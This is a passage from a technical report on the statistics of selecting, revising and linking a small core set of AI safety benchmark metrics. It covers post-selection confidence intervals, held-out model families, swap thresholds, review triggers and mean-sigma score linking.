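After estimating the quality of the set on the held-out models, the evaluator may be tempted to rerun the selection on the full table to get a better set. If the new set differs from the old one, the estimate doesn't apply to it. The evaluator can publish either the old set with its estimate or the new set without one.

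### Intervals that hold for any choice

Berk and colleagues use a different method, which needs no held-out data. They widen the intervals for all the possible choices until there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true values simultaneously. The interval for the evaluator's choice is then valid, whatever rule the evaluator used to make it.

The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. To cover all 658,008 possible sets of five from a suite of 40, each interval has to extend about 5.38 standard errors, which makes it 2.7 times the usual width. That's a modest increase for so many candidates, but the 5.38 figure is only right if the errors follow a normal distribution even in its extreme tails,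 and a table of 100 models contains almost no evidence about those.

Berk and colleagues derive the correction for the weights in a regression. With p possible predictors there are p × 2^(p−1) different weights, because each predictor has its own weight in every set that contains it. The interval's width grows roughly with √(2 log p) in the best case, when the predictors are uncorrelated, and with √p in the worst case. For 95% intervals and a known error variance, the multiplier on the standard error is between about 3.0 and 5.6 with 20 predictors, and between 3.5 and 11.1 with 100. Correlated metrics therefore make both selection and post-selection inference harder.

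Limiting the search in advance can narrow the intervals, because they then have fewer possibilities to cover. Berk and colleagues suggest capping the set's size and requiring certain predictors in every set. These limits correspond to the fixed size and mandatory metrics of a core set, and the evaluator must choose both without looking at the scores.

The method assumes normally distributed errors of equal variance, which describes safety scores poorly. A model that passes 99% of items has much less random variation in its score than one that passes 70%. *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger, 2016) extends the approach to non-normal errors, unequal variances and pass/fail outcomes. Its guarantee is approximate, becoming exact as the number of observations grows, and requires independent observations.

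Widening an interval also doesn't change the estimate at its centre. In the example of 20 equally good sets, the corrected interval contains the true R² of 0.60, but the evaluator still publishes an estimate of 0.69. The wider interval doesn't help readers who remember only that figure. Data splitting corrects the estimate itself.

### Intervals that take the choice into account

An evaluator who followed one known rule doesn't need intervals that cover every possible choice. In *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) calculate intervals conditional on the selection, considering only the datasets that would have led to the same choice.

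Picking the best of several candidate sets is a simple case. Suppose the best-looking set has an estimated R² of 0.62 and the runner-up has 0.45, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The winner's estimate had to be above 0.45, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off at 0.45. Since 0.62 is far from the cutoff, correcting for the selection hardly matters, and the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.72, as it would with no selection.

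If the runner-up instead has 0.61, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.69. A good set might score just above the runner-up through bad luck, but a much worse set would also score there in the rare cases where it was chosen. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the interval has to include both.

Lee and colleagues work this out for the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors by penalising large weights. On a diabetes dataset, the lasso kept four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were about as short as uncorrected ones. Data splitting made the intervals 1.41 times as wide, and the method of Berk and colleagues made them 1.36 times as wide. One of the four variables looked statistically significant without a correction, but not after any of the three corrections.

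Near-ties are common among safety metrics, so very long intervals would be common too. In *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020) report that the expected length of Lee-type intervals is typically infinite. They also examine a compromise called data carving, in which the evaluator chooses on a share f of the data but estimates on all of it, conditional on the choice. They prove that data carving intervals are always shorter than those from splitting the same data, which are 1 ÷ √(1 − f) times the ordinary width.

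Both methods require a formal selection rule that the evaluator followed exactly, and a formula for how the estimate varies among datasets that lead to the same choice. Lee and colleagues provide that formula for regression weights after the lasso. An evaluator who used greedy selection would have to derive a new formula for the R² of the chosen set, which is a lot of work for a table that will change in a few months.

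### Why a stable rule needs a smaller correction

*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) links the size of the correction to how strongly the choice depends on the data. It compares the selection rule with an oracle that knows the rule and the data's population but hasn't seen the data. The oracle guesses the choice by drawing from a fixed probability distribution. A rule is η-stable if, for nearly every dataset, it makes no choice more than e^η times as likely as the oracle does.

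An evaluator who wants a 95% interval can then calculate an ordinary one, but with a permitted error of

0.05 × e^(−η)

instead of 0.05, plus a small allowance for the exceptional datasets.

If the evaluator fixed the set in advance, the oracle can always guess it, so η is 0 and the interval needs no correction. If the rule is equally likely to pick any of 20 sets, the oracle gives each a probability of 1/20. Once the data are known, the rule picks one set with certainty, so e^η is 20. The permitted error is then 0.05 ÷ 20, the same as in the Bonferroni correction. If the rule is equally likely to pick either of two sets, e^η is 2 and the interval is just 14% wider than usual.

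This kind of stability is different from the agreement between chosen sets measured in the previous section. A rule that picks a set at random, ignoring the scores, would show no agreement beyond chance, but it is perfectly stable in Zrnic and Jordan's sense because its choice doesn't depend on the data. An evaluator therefore can't put an agreement score into the formula. Selection frequencies from resampled tables are closer to the quantity the formula uses, but they are estimated from the same data and come with no guarantee.

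To get a guarantee, Zrnic and Jordan make the rule stable by adding random noise to each candidate's estimate before picking the winner. The amount of noise determines η. With 20 candidates and η set to 1, one version of their formula gives an interval extending 2.60 standard errors on either side, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni and 2.82 for a refinement they credit to Benjamini and colleagues.

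The method needs a lot of noise when there are few data. In this example the noise has a standard deviation of about nine standard errors, or 0.46 on the R² scale, which would hide any realistic difference between candidate sets. The method suits problems where one candidate is far ahead. In Zrnic and Jordan's simulations with 50 observations and 50 to 200 features, it picked better features than data splitting at about the same interval width. For a small score matrix, their result is more useful as a reason to prefer stable rules, such as selecting groups of near-copies instead of individual metrics.

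The table compares the methods for the best-looking of 20 sets, when an estimate from all the models has a standard error of 0.05.

| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 0.10 | Contains the true value only 60% of the time if the sets are equally good |
| **Data splitting, half and half** | 0.14 | Rests the choice on half the models |
| **Bonferroni** | 0.15 | Leaves the estimate itself too high |
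| **Conditional on the choice** | About 0.10 for a clear winner, with no upper limit | Needs an exact formal rule |
| **Added noise, η = 1** | 0.13 | Often picks a worse set |

### Related models and overlapping splits

Models from one family are not independent observations. Developers often train several models from the same base or on much the same data, so if a core set overestimates the truthfulness of one, it will probably overestimate the others too. Take 100 models in 20 families of five, and suppose that the prediction errors within a family correlate at 0.6. The table then holds as much information as

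100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 29

independent models, and the error bars should be about 1.8 times as wide as a formula for 100 models would suggest.

As in the stability check, the evaluator should hold out whole families of models instead of splitting the models at random. None of the more elaborate corrections removes this need. Zrnic and Jordan's theorem allows dependent data, but only if the ordinary intervals it widens already account for the dependence.

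Repeated splits of one table raise a similar issue. Because Smola's 50 splits overlap so heavily, the 50 differences between two selection methods are far from 50 independent results. A naive standard error divides their standard deviation s by √50. Smola used a correction by Nadeau and Bengio:

standard error = s × √(1/50 + held-out models ÷ training models)

With nine training models for every held-out one, this gives s × √(0.02 + 0.11), which is 2.6 times the naive figure. Running more splits reduces only the first term. After 1,000 splits the corrected standard error would still be about 0.33s, compared with 0.36s after 50, because the number of models hasn't changed.

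The error bars from a single split by release date leave out a different source of uncertainty. For those tests, Smola resampled the new models to get an interval but kept the chosen set of metrics fixed. The interval therefore reflects chance in which new models were released, but not the possibility that slightly different old models might have led to a different set of metrics.

### How held-out models wear out

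A held-out group gives an unbiased estimate only once. If the evaluator tries several sets on it and keeps the best, the group has become part of the selection data, and the estimate for the chosen set will again tend to be too high because of the winner's curse.

Repeated revisions can unintentionally raise a core set's published quality without improving the set. Suppose an evaluator uses the same held-out models for years. At each revision, the evaluator compares the current set with one new candidate and keeps whichever has the higher held-out R². If all the sets are equally good and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the chosen set's R² will be too high by an average of 0.03 after the first revision and 0.08 after the tenth.

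Using held-out models to choose an analysis method also makes their results a less reliable estimate of how good the set is. Smola tried 14 other ways of estimating the correlations among the published scores of leading models. The simplest, which calculates each correlation only from the models with both scores, raised facility location's held-out R² from 0.053 to 0.291. Smola kept the original method to avoid choosing an estimator after seeing its results. If he had switched and reported 0.291, that figure would have had the same flaw as the promised R², because he would have used the same models to choose the estimator and to evaluate it.

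Models released since the last revision provide the best protection. At each revision, the evaluator can test the set on these models, use them for one published estimate, and then add them to the table for future choices. If too few models have appeared, postponing the estimate is better than reusing the old group. An evaluator who reuses held-out models should publish how many sets and methods have been tried on them, so that readers can judge how much of the result may be due to luck.

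Adaptive data analysis studies how to reuse data safely. Zrnic and Jordan trace the field to differential privacy, a way of adding noise to published statistics so that readers can learn little about any one person. Noise can also limit how much the evaluator learns about the held-out data from each result, but with a few dozen models it would probably hide the differences the evaluator wants to measure. Correcting for a search over possible swaps is a separate task that belongs in the rules for revising the set.

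### A default for 30 to 200 models

Most evaluators will have a table of this size. Tables at the top of the range are large enough to split, but those at the bottom are too small. Suppose a core set's predictions of an omitted metric correlate at 0.7 with the true scores, for an R² of about 0.49. If the evaluator holds out a third of 30 models, the 95% interval for R² runs from 0.02 to 0.85. With a third of 100 models it runs from 0.22 to 0.71, and with a third of 200, from 0.31 to 0.65. All three intervals would be wider if the models were related.

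A reasonable default is therefore:

1. Before looking at any correlations, write down the candidates, the mandatory metrics, the size of the set, the similarity measure and the quality figure to report.
2. Group the models by base model where it is known, and otherwise by developer.
3. With fewer than about 100 models, leave out each family in turn, repeat the entire selection on the rest and predict the scores of the family left out. Then choose the final set using all the models.
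4. With 100 models or more, from at least 15 or so families, set aside a third of the families at random. Choose the set on the others, estimate its quality once and publish that set.

The cut-offs of 100 models and 15 families are matters of judgement. Repeating everything in step 3, including grouping near-copies and breaking ties, is more important. If the evaluator groups the metrics once on the full table, the families left out have already influenced the choice.

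The evaluator should label the third step's result as an estimate of the procedure's quality. They should also report the result for each family, because the average can look good even when the set predicts one developer's models badly. With only a handful of families, these separate results are more informative than a confidence interval. In the fourth step, the evaluator can calculate an interval by resampling the held-out families.

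Petrova and Burden's table of 24 models from nine developers would need the third step, which would still give only a rough answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 134 models could be enough for the fourth step if they come from enough families.

Here is an invented example of a good report: "On 45 models from eight families that we did not use to choose the set, the set predicted the omitted metrics with an R² of 0.52 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.68). On the models we did use, the R² was 0.71." Publishing both numbers lets readers see how much less accurate the set's predictions are on new models.

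Simultaneous intervals are a useful fallback when the evaluator has a shortlist and no models to hold out. If a committee informally picks one of six sets, a Bonferroni correction for six widens the interval by about 35%. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the committee decided.

### When no correction is needed

An evaluator who fixed the set before seeing the data can use ordinary error bars. This applies to a set chosen last year and tested on models released since then, or to one that another organisation chose using different models. It also applies to metrics chosen for cost, a legal requirement or the severity of a harm, as long as the scores didn't influence the choice. An evaluator who drops a test because every model in the table passes it has used the scores, even without an algorithm.

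One model's score on fresh items needs no correction either. If a new model passes 285 of 300 randomly drawn items on H1, its pass rate is 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The evaluator may have picked H1 from 40 candidates, but that choice was based on other models' answers, so it can't have biased this model's score.

The exemption doesn't apply if the evaluator runs all 40 tests on the new model and then decides which result to highlight. It also doesn't apply to the old scores used to choose the core set. If H1 was chosen partly because one developer's models stood out on it, their lead in those scores is probably exaggerated, and the evaluator should measure it again with new items before publishing it.

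## Deciding whether to swap a metric, add one or change nothing

New tests and models keep appearing after an evaluator publishes a core set. When a promising test appears, the evaluator can replace a current member with it, add it to the set or change nothing. The evaluator can compare these options by coverage, but coverage alone isn't enough to decide between them.

### The gain from adding and the gain from swapping

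Let F(S) be the coverage of a core set S. The gain from adding an outside metric j is

F(S with j added) − F(S),

and the gain from swapping a member i for j is

F(S with i removed and j added) − F(S).

Facility location measures coverage by how well the best proxy in the set represents each metric. Adding a metric therefore never lowers coverage, but a swap can, because removing the old metric may leave others without a good proxy.

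In the invented suite, the core set H1, T and D has a coverage of 4.30 out of 5, calculated with squared correlations. A research group then publishes N, a new test of refusing harmful requests. N correlates at 0.95 with both H1 and H2, −0.75 with O, 0.3 with D and 0 with T. The table shows how some possible changes would affect coverage of the original five metrics.

| Change to H1, T and D | Gain with squared correlations | Gain with negative correlations set to zero first |
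|---|---|---|
| **Replace H1 with N** | 0.07 | about 0 |
| **Replace H1 with O** | −0.32 | −0.63 |
| **Replace T or D with O** | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| **Add N** | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| **Add H2** | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Add O** | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Replacing H1 with N raises total coverage slightly but does not improve the measurement of refusal. N covers H1 and H2 at 0.90 each, for a total of 1.80, while H1 covers itself fully and H2 at 0.81, for a total of 1.81. The gain comes entirely from O, which N covers at 0.56 and H1 at 0.49. The higher figure only means that models that do well on N do badly on O slightly more consistently than models that do well on H1, which is no reason to prefer N. The gain disappears when the evaluator sets negative correlations to zero.

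The 0.07 gain could also easily be noise. With 40 unrelated models and normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 0.05, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above zero.

Adding O, by contrast, gives readers information that H1 doesn't. With 40 models, the 95% interval for the correlation between O and H1 runs from −0.83 to −0.50. H1 therefore explains between 25% and 69% of the variation in O, and the gain from adding O is between 0.31 and 0.75. Even the upper figure for H1 is below the R² of 0.8 suggested earlier for a usable proxy. A better H1 score also predicts more refusals of harmless requests, so adding O shows readers the other side of that trade-off.

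### Correcting for the number of possible swaps

N may also look good only because the evaluator compared many metrics. With five metrics in the core set and 40 outside it, there are 5 × 40 = 200 possible swaps. If all 200 were worthless and their errors were independent, about ten would still pass an ordinary one-sided 5% test, which requires a gain of 1.64 standard errors. Because of the winner's curse, the best-looking swap would appear about 2.7 standard errors better than no change.

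A Bonferroni correction for 200 swaps raises the required gain to about 3.5 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.05, a swap would have to raise coverage by about 0.19. A real gain as small as N's would need more than 300 unrelated models to reach 3.5 standard errors.

The figure of 0.07 is slightly biased against N, because H1 is one of the five metrics to cover and N isn't. Counting both, or neither, among the metrics to cover raises the gain to 0.17, or about 2.4 standard errors. That would be enough if the evaluator had considered only this swap. But even the invented suite, with three members and three outside metrics, allows nine swaps, which raises the threshold to about 2.5 standard errors.

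The Bonferroni correction is conservative here because the swaps overlap. For example, all the swaps that bring in N depend on the same scores for N. The evaluator can lower the threshold by considering fewer swaps, as long as they choose those swaps before seeing the scores. If each of the five members can be replaced only by one of four named near-copies, there are 20 swaps and the threshold falls to 2.8 standard errors. The evaluator can also find the best swap on the existing table and test only that one on models released since. The threshold is then 1.64 standard errors, though the standard error will be larger if there are few new models.

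Passing the statistical test shows only that a gain is probably real. It may still be too small to justify the disruption. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that replacing benchmarks one after another carries costs of curation, adoption and standardisation. The evaluator also has to bridge the old and new scores, and developers have to change their testing. A swap based on coverage should therefore satisfy

gain > z × standard error + c,

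where z is the corrected threshold and c is the smallest gain worth a break in the series. The evaluator has to choose c in advance, and the choice is a matter of judgement. If c is 0.1, or a tenth of one metric's variation, N's gain of 0.07 would fail even if the evaluator knew it exactly.

### A rule for changing the set

These considerations lead to a simple rule:

1. Swap when the new test measures the same thing better, because the old one is saturated, leaked or badly scored.
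2. Add when no member of the set is a usable proxy for a named harm.
3. Otherwise, keep the current set.

The first part stops the evaluator from swapping a metric for one that measures a different trait. With negative correlations set to zero, replacing T or D with O appears to raise coverage by 0.16. But O doesn't measure truthfulness or deception, so the swap would give up one kind of safety information to get another. Coverage doesn't measure which harm matters more, so the swap needs a separate argument for that.

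A new test that correlates highly with one already in the set is better suited to replacing that test than to joining it. Sha and Zhao advise benchmark maintainers to check that a new test's highest positive correlation with any existing test is below 0.7, and warn that a test above 0.9 adds little. By that standard, N shouldn't be added alongside H1, but it would be an excellent substitute if H1 failed.

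The evaluator should measure the correlation between the old test, H1, and the new test, N, on models that H1 could still tell apart. Once H1 scores bunch near 100%, the correlation might be only 0.3, and the evaluator could mistakenly conclude that N measures something new.

Once a test has failed, its scores should no longer count towards coverage, because nobody needs to predict them. Suppose H1 correlates at only 0.4 with H2 and −0.3 with O among recent models, while N still correlates at 0.95 with H2 and −0.75 with O. Replacing H1 with N then raises the joint coverage of H2 and O from 0.25 to 1.47, an increase far above any reasonable threshold.

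Some leaks don't show up in correlations. If every developer trains on the leaked items, all the scores may rise while the ranking stays the same. In that case, the evidence of the leak is the reason for the swap, and coverage only helps to check that the replacement is adequate. The threshold of 3.5 standard errors is for swaps justified only by higher coverage.

**Adding.** The second part requires a named harm because even a test that produced random numbers would raise coverage, by about twice as much as O does when coverage is calculated with squared correlations. The evaluator has to say who or what the harm affects and show that the test passes the admission checklist and that no metric already in the set predicts its results well enough for the decision at hand. For over-refusal, the harm is that people don't get help that would have been safe to give.

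This part of the rule can make a core set grow, since new harms appear more often than old ones vanish. If the set has a fixed size, adding O means removing another metric, and removing H1, T or D loses about a third of a metric's coverage when coverage is calculated from squared correlations. The evaluator can either accept and explain that loss or openly raise the limit on the set's size. If O stays out of the set, its scores should still count in the coverage calculation.

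The third part, keeping the set unchanged, prevents changes that bring no benefit. In Smola's stability checks on the merged leaderboards, very different sets predicted about equally well, so an evaluator who reran the selection at every review could replace most of the set each time without improving its predictions.

One objection is that a high statistical threshold for changing the set favours whoever chose the first one, since developers may defend a test because their models do well on it. The exception for documented defects answers part of this objection, because a critic who finds a leak doesn't have to meet the threshold. At each review, the evaluator can also publish the coverage of the best available set next to that of the current one, so that readers can see how much coverage is lost by keeping the current set.

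### Limits on keeping a good set with few changes

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, called consistent submodular maximisation. Candidates arrive one at a time, and a method can keep at most k of them. After each arrival it can make only a limited number of changes, known as its recourse. Researchers compare the value of its set with that of the best set of k that could be chosen from all the candidates seen so far.

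Rerunning greedy selection after every arrival keeps the set's value high but can replace every member. *Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grid of items in which each candidate covers one row or one column. Rows and columns overlap where they cross, so a set of k rows or k columns covers more than a mixed set of the same size. Rows and columns arrive alternately, and tiny differences in weight favour the newest. The best set therefore switches between the latest k rows and the latest k columns, and all k members change with every arrival.

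Limiting the changes avoids this but lowers the value that a method can guarantee. Suppose a core set has ten narrow tests, each covering a different harm, and many similar tests for other harms remain outside it. A new broad test covers exactly the ten harms already in the set, so adding it gains nothing. But the broad test and nine of the outside tests would together cover 19 harms. An evaluator who can bring in only one test per revision still covers ten, or 53% of the best possible coverage.

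This share approaches one half as the set grows, so no method with a fixed number of changes and no randomness can guarantee more than half. Random choices help because the worst-case sequence can no longer be built around the particular tests in the set. In *The Cost of Consistency*, Dütting, Fusco and colleagues (2024) prove that the best possible guarantee with random choices is 2/3, or 3/4 for coverage functions, which count how much a set covers. Facility location is a coverage function because one can cut each similarity into slices and count the slices that the set covers.

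Reaching those guarantees may take an impractical amount of computation. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Fu, Zhang and Tao, 2026) proves that the best guarantee for efficient methods is 2 − √2, or about 58.6%. Its method always keeps the first few greedy picks and draws the rest at random from the next ones on the list. With four places, for example, it might keep the first two picks and draw two of the next four. This limit doesn't apply to facility location, where efficient methods that make limited changes can get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the same guarantee as ordinary greedy selection.

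Limiting changes lowers the value a method can guarantee, even when all future arrivals are known. *Consistent Submodular Maximization with Full Foresight* (Balkanski, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that have the whole sequence of arrivals in advance and unlimited computing power. The best guarantee is then 3/4 of the optimal value without randomness and about 0.794 with it.

The grid again shows why. Suppose a method holds all k rows of a k × k grid and has to replace them gradually with the columns, which are becoming more valuable. Halfway through, it holds k/2 rows and k/2 columns. Together these miss a quarter of the grid, while the best set covers all of it.

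| Method, with a fixed number of changes per arrival | Best guarantee for any submodular objective | Best guarantee for coverage functions |
|---|---|---|
| **No randomness, future unknown** | between 0.382 and 1/2 | between 0.382 and 1/2 |
| **Random choices, future unknown** | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| **Random choices, future unknown, efficient** | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| **No randomness, future known** | 3/4 | 3/4 |
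| **Random choices, future known** | 0.794 | 0.794 |

Retiring tests makes the problem harder. If most of a set's value comes from one member, losing it may require many replacements. *A General Framework for Dynamic Consistent Submodular Maximization* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) allows both arrivals and removals, and guarantees almost half of the best value with a bounded number of changes at each step.

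### What the limits mean for ten metrics

These results are for the worst possible sequence of arrivals, so they don't predict how much an evaluator will lose by keeping a set stable. They also assume that the exact value of every set is available, whereas coverage is calculated from estimated correlations.

A fixed limit on changes also means little for a small set. If a swap counts as two changes, an evaluator with ten metrics can make at most 20 changes at once, by replacing all ten. Fu and colleagues' general method for turning a one-off selection method into one that limits changes allows up to 130 per arrival at its strictest setting, so it places no restriction on a set of ten. At that setting, it guarantees only about 22% of the best value.

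With so few metrics, the evaluator can calculate the actual loss from keeping the old set. In the invented suite, the best set of three after N arrives is N, T and D, with coverage of 4.37. Keeping H1, T and D retains 98% of that, compared with the worst-case limits of 50% to 79%.

The theory is more useful as a reason to avoid a strict limit of one change per revision. A single new metric, such as the broad test above, can make several existing ones redundant at once. Swapping metrics one at a time may then leave the set with a poor mix for years, so the evaluator should allow for an occasional large revision.

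Buchbinder, Naor and Wajc (2025), in *Chasing Submodular Objectives, and Submodular Maximization via Cutting Planes*, support this by counting changes over the whole sequence instead of limiting each step. If the objective stays fixed and candidates are added but never removed, a method can stay close to the best value while the average number of changes per added candidate grows only with the logarithm of the set's size.

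An evaluator could apply the same idea by rebuilding the set only when its coverage falls below, say, 90% of the best available. In the invented suite, that would happen once some other set of three covered more than 4.78. As long as the suite and the correlations stayed the same, the evaluator would rebuild at most once, because coverage can't exceed 5 and so the rebuilt set could never fall below 90% again. In practice both change, so rebuilding could happen more often.

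Research on these methods also supports requiring a clear margin before a swap. A simple older rule records how much value each member added when it entered, and replaces the weakest member only if a newcomer adds at least twice as much. In their first paper, Dütting and colleagues compared this rule with two new ones that accept a newcomer only if it adds a large enough share of the whole set's value. When used to choose 20 people to influence a Facebook network, the rules reached similar values, but the older one made about 25 times as many changes.

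Such rules can be too strict for a safety suite. H1, T and D added 2.39, 1.07 and 0.84 when they entered the invented set, so the older rule would require a new metric to add at least 1.68. It would rightly reject N, which adds 0.17, but it would also reject O. A rule based on coverage alone doesn't reflect that O measures a harm the set otherwise misses.

### How chosen sets fared on later models

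An evaluator who keeps a set for years needs to know whether it will still represent the suite. Smola tested this by choosing five benchmarks based on older models and using them to predict the scores of newer models. The table gives the results for facility location. The last column shows the R² when old and new models were mixed at random, with the same numbers used for choosing and testing.

| Score matrix | Models used to choose | New models | R², chosen set | R², random set | R², chosen set, dates mixed |
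|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HELM Lite, general capability tests** | 30 | 61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| **Text-embedding tasks** | 263 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| **Open LLM Leaderboard, split at October 2024** | 1,252 | 3,229 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| **Open LLM Leaderboard, split at January 2025** | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| **Open LLM Leaderboard, split at March 2025** | 4,144 | 334 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

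The chosen sets beat random ones in every row and mostly did about as well on later models as on a random mixture of models from different dates. But when R² is measured against the new models' own average, it falls to 0.37 on HELM Lite, about 0.31 below the corresponding figure for mixed dates.

The evidence doesn't show how quickly a set becomes outdated. On data from Epoch AI, the R² was 0.88 for a split at July 2024, 0.64 for January 2025, 0.46 for July 2025 and 0.44 for January 2026. Each figure describes a different set, chosen at a different date and tested on different models, so the decline doesn't measure how a single set ages. The new models also scored far above the old ones, which inflates the figures, especially the earliest. Smola has only one split for each setting and calls the rate of ageing an open question.

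To measure ageing, an evaluator would have to keep one set of metrics fixed and track how well it predicts. Every six months, the evaluator could test it on the models released since the last check and compare it with a new set chosen using all earlier models. If only the fixed set predicts less accurately, the choice of metrics has aged. If both sets get worse by the same amount, the new models are harder to predict and revising the set wouldn't help.

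A metric sometimes appears to age because scores are near the ceiling. Sha and Zhao followed 134 agents on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. The effective dimensionality of the task results fell by 28%, as if the tasks had become more alike. But the decline disappeared among the 70 tasks whose variance had hardly changed. Adding one early agent to the later group also raised the dimensionality in 86% of trials.

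A test that looks redundant on this year's models could distinguish between models again when a developer tries a different training method. An evaluator who removes it from the core set should therefore keep it in the wider suite.

All of these results come from capability scores. No comparable study has followed a core set of safety metrics, and *EvalSafetyGap* leaves open even the question of whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster. Answering it would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated scores and estimates of uncertainty.

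### Review dates and trigger events

Nobody knows how fast a core set becomes outdated, so the evaluator can't derive the right interval between reviews. Sha and Zhao recommend recalculating effective dimensionality every quarter, which is sensible for monitoring but too frequent for changing the set. If a table has 100 models and ten more are added in a quarter, standard errors shrink by only about 5%, so the evaluator is mostly looking at the same data again.

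Frequent reviews give an evaluator more chances to swap a metric because of noise. An evaluator who considers 200 possible swaps at each of four reviews a year makes 800 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false swap that year below 5%, the evaluator has to raise the threshold for a swap from about 3.5 standard errors, which is enough for a single review, to about 3.8.

A yearly review is a reasonable default for changes based on coverage. The fixed date makes it harder to time a change to suit a product release and gives developers notice. But a yearly review is too slow when a test's answers leak in the second month, or when models start causing a harm that the set doesn't measure.

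Evaluators therefore need trigger events as well. San Joaquin and colleagues list several reasons for retiring a benchmark that can serve as triggers, including saturation, memorised items, a high rate of labelling errors and a task that has become obsolete. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators write procedures for revision and retirement at the design stage, for use once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. For a core set, the triggers and responses could look like this:

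| Event | Evidence | Response before the next review |
|---|---|---|
| **Test items leak** | The items appear in training data, or models do much better on them than on fresh items | Suspend the metric and use its reserve |
| **The best models tie** | A saturation index of 0.7 or more at two checks in a row | Prepare a harder version |
| **The scorer is unreliable** | Human checks find more errors than the admission limit allows | Rescore the stored answers, or suspend the metric |
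| **The meaning of the harm changes** | A new law or pattern of use no longer matches the items | Rewrite the items and label the version |
| **Models fail in a new way** | An incident, or a test result that others have repeated | Add a test provisionally |

If a deliberately unsafe model still fails a threshold test, saturation shouldn't prompt a change to the test. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can reflect real progress.

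The fourth trigger matters more for safety than for subjects like mathematics. Li and colleagues note that safety benchmarks often measure concepts that shift as society changes, and that people use models in languages and settings the original test didn't cover. A benchmark can therefore become a worse measure of the intended harm even if its correlations stay the same. Li and colleagues also observe that benchmarks have nothing like the version numbers and retirement notices that warn users of software libraries, but a core set can include both.

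Loosely defined trigger events are open to abuse. A developer whose model has just done badly on a test has a reason to look for faults in that test. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance what evidence a trigger requires, and publish the disputed score along with the reason for suspending the test. At the next yearly review, the evaluator should apply the full rule to any new test added through a trigger.

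Emergency swaps are easier if each metric has a named reserve. In the invented suite, losing H1 cuts coverage from 4.30 to 2.22, but replacing H1 with H2 restores the full 4.30. D has no substitute, because no other test in the suite measures deception. An evaluator who can fund only one reserve should make it a second version of D, with new tasks that stay private until they are needed.

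## Keeping scores comparable after a change

Replacing a metric changes the published numbers even when the models stay the same. Suppose an evaluator replaces H1, a refusal test in the invented suite, with the harder test N, and six older models have been tested on both. They average 82% on H1 and 60% on N, so a chart that switches from one test to the other would show refusals of harmful requests falling by 22 points. A release threshold set for H1 also can't be applied unchanged to N. One of the six models meets a 90% threshold on H1, but none does on N.

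Linking puts scores from an old and a new test on the same scale. It requires either models that were tested on both or items that appear in both.

### Running both tests on the same models

After introducing a new test, an evaluator should keep running the old one for a while and publish both scores. For a core set reviewed yearly, a year is a reasonable overlap because several developers usually release new models in that time.

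Running the new test on older models adds to the overlap, but companies withdraw old models, so the evaluator should include some open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. A model that runs only on a company's servers can also change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe two checks for this. One estimates the model's trait from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate. The other compares the model's answers with stored ones, which can reveal a substitute that refuses just as often as the original. This check has to allow for some disagreement, since the same model doesn't always give the same answer.

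Some changes need no link. If only the scorer has changed, the evaluator can rescore stored answers. If the new test is a subset of the old one, the evaluator can compute the old models' scores on it from stored results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses such a subset of the physics benchmark CritPt v2. It dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. If a model solves those 30 and half of the others, the same model scores 71% on the full test and 50% on the subset.

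### Mean-sigma linking with six models

When the items are new, the simplest method is mean-sigma linking, which matches the averages and standard deviations (SD) of the two tests:

linked score = average on H1 + (SD of H1 ÷ SD of N) × (score on N − average on N)

Here are invented scores for the six models.

| Model | H1 | N | N on H1's scale | Difference from H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 72 | 42 | 73 | +1 |
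| **B** | 76 | 44 | 74 | −2 |
| **C** | 80 | 64 | 84 | +4 |
| **D** | 84 | 62 | 83 | −1 |
| **E** | 88 | 66 | 85 | −3 |
| **F** | 92 | 82 | 93 | +1 |

The standard deviations are about 7.5 on H1 and 15 on N, so one point on N corresponds to half a point on H1. The formula becomes 82 + 0.5 × (N − 60), and a seventh model that scores 70 on N gets a linked score of 87.

That 87 is uncertain for two reasons. First, six models determine the line only roughly. If scores are close to normally distributed, the standard error of the line is about

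SD of H1 × √((1 − r) × (2 + (1 + r) × z²) ÷ n),

where r is the correlation between the tests (0.94 here), n is the number of models and z is how many standard deviations the new score is from the average on N. This comes to 1.2 points for a score of 70 and 2.3 for a score of 90. The error is largest at the extremes, which is unfortunate because the best new models tend to score there.

Second, individual models fall above or below the line, typically by 2.8 points in this example. Together, the two errors give a standard error of about 3.1 points. With only six models to estimate the scatter, the 95% interval for the seventh model's H1 score runs from about 78 to 96.

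The link is more useful for trends. The average of ten new models that score around 70 would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing more new models would barely reduce that standard error, because they all share the line's error of 1.2 points. Halving the line's error would take 24 models scored on both tests.

Ordinary regression would predict a single model's H1 score slightly more accurately, but it pulls predictions towards the average. New models would look more alike than old ones only because the evaluator had converted their scores.

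A straight line can also give impossible scores, such as 102% on H1 for a perfect score on N. For models that score well above the range of the six, the evaluator should report the N score without converting it.

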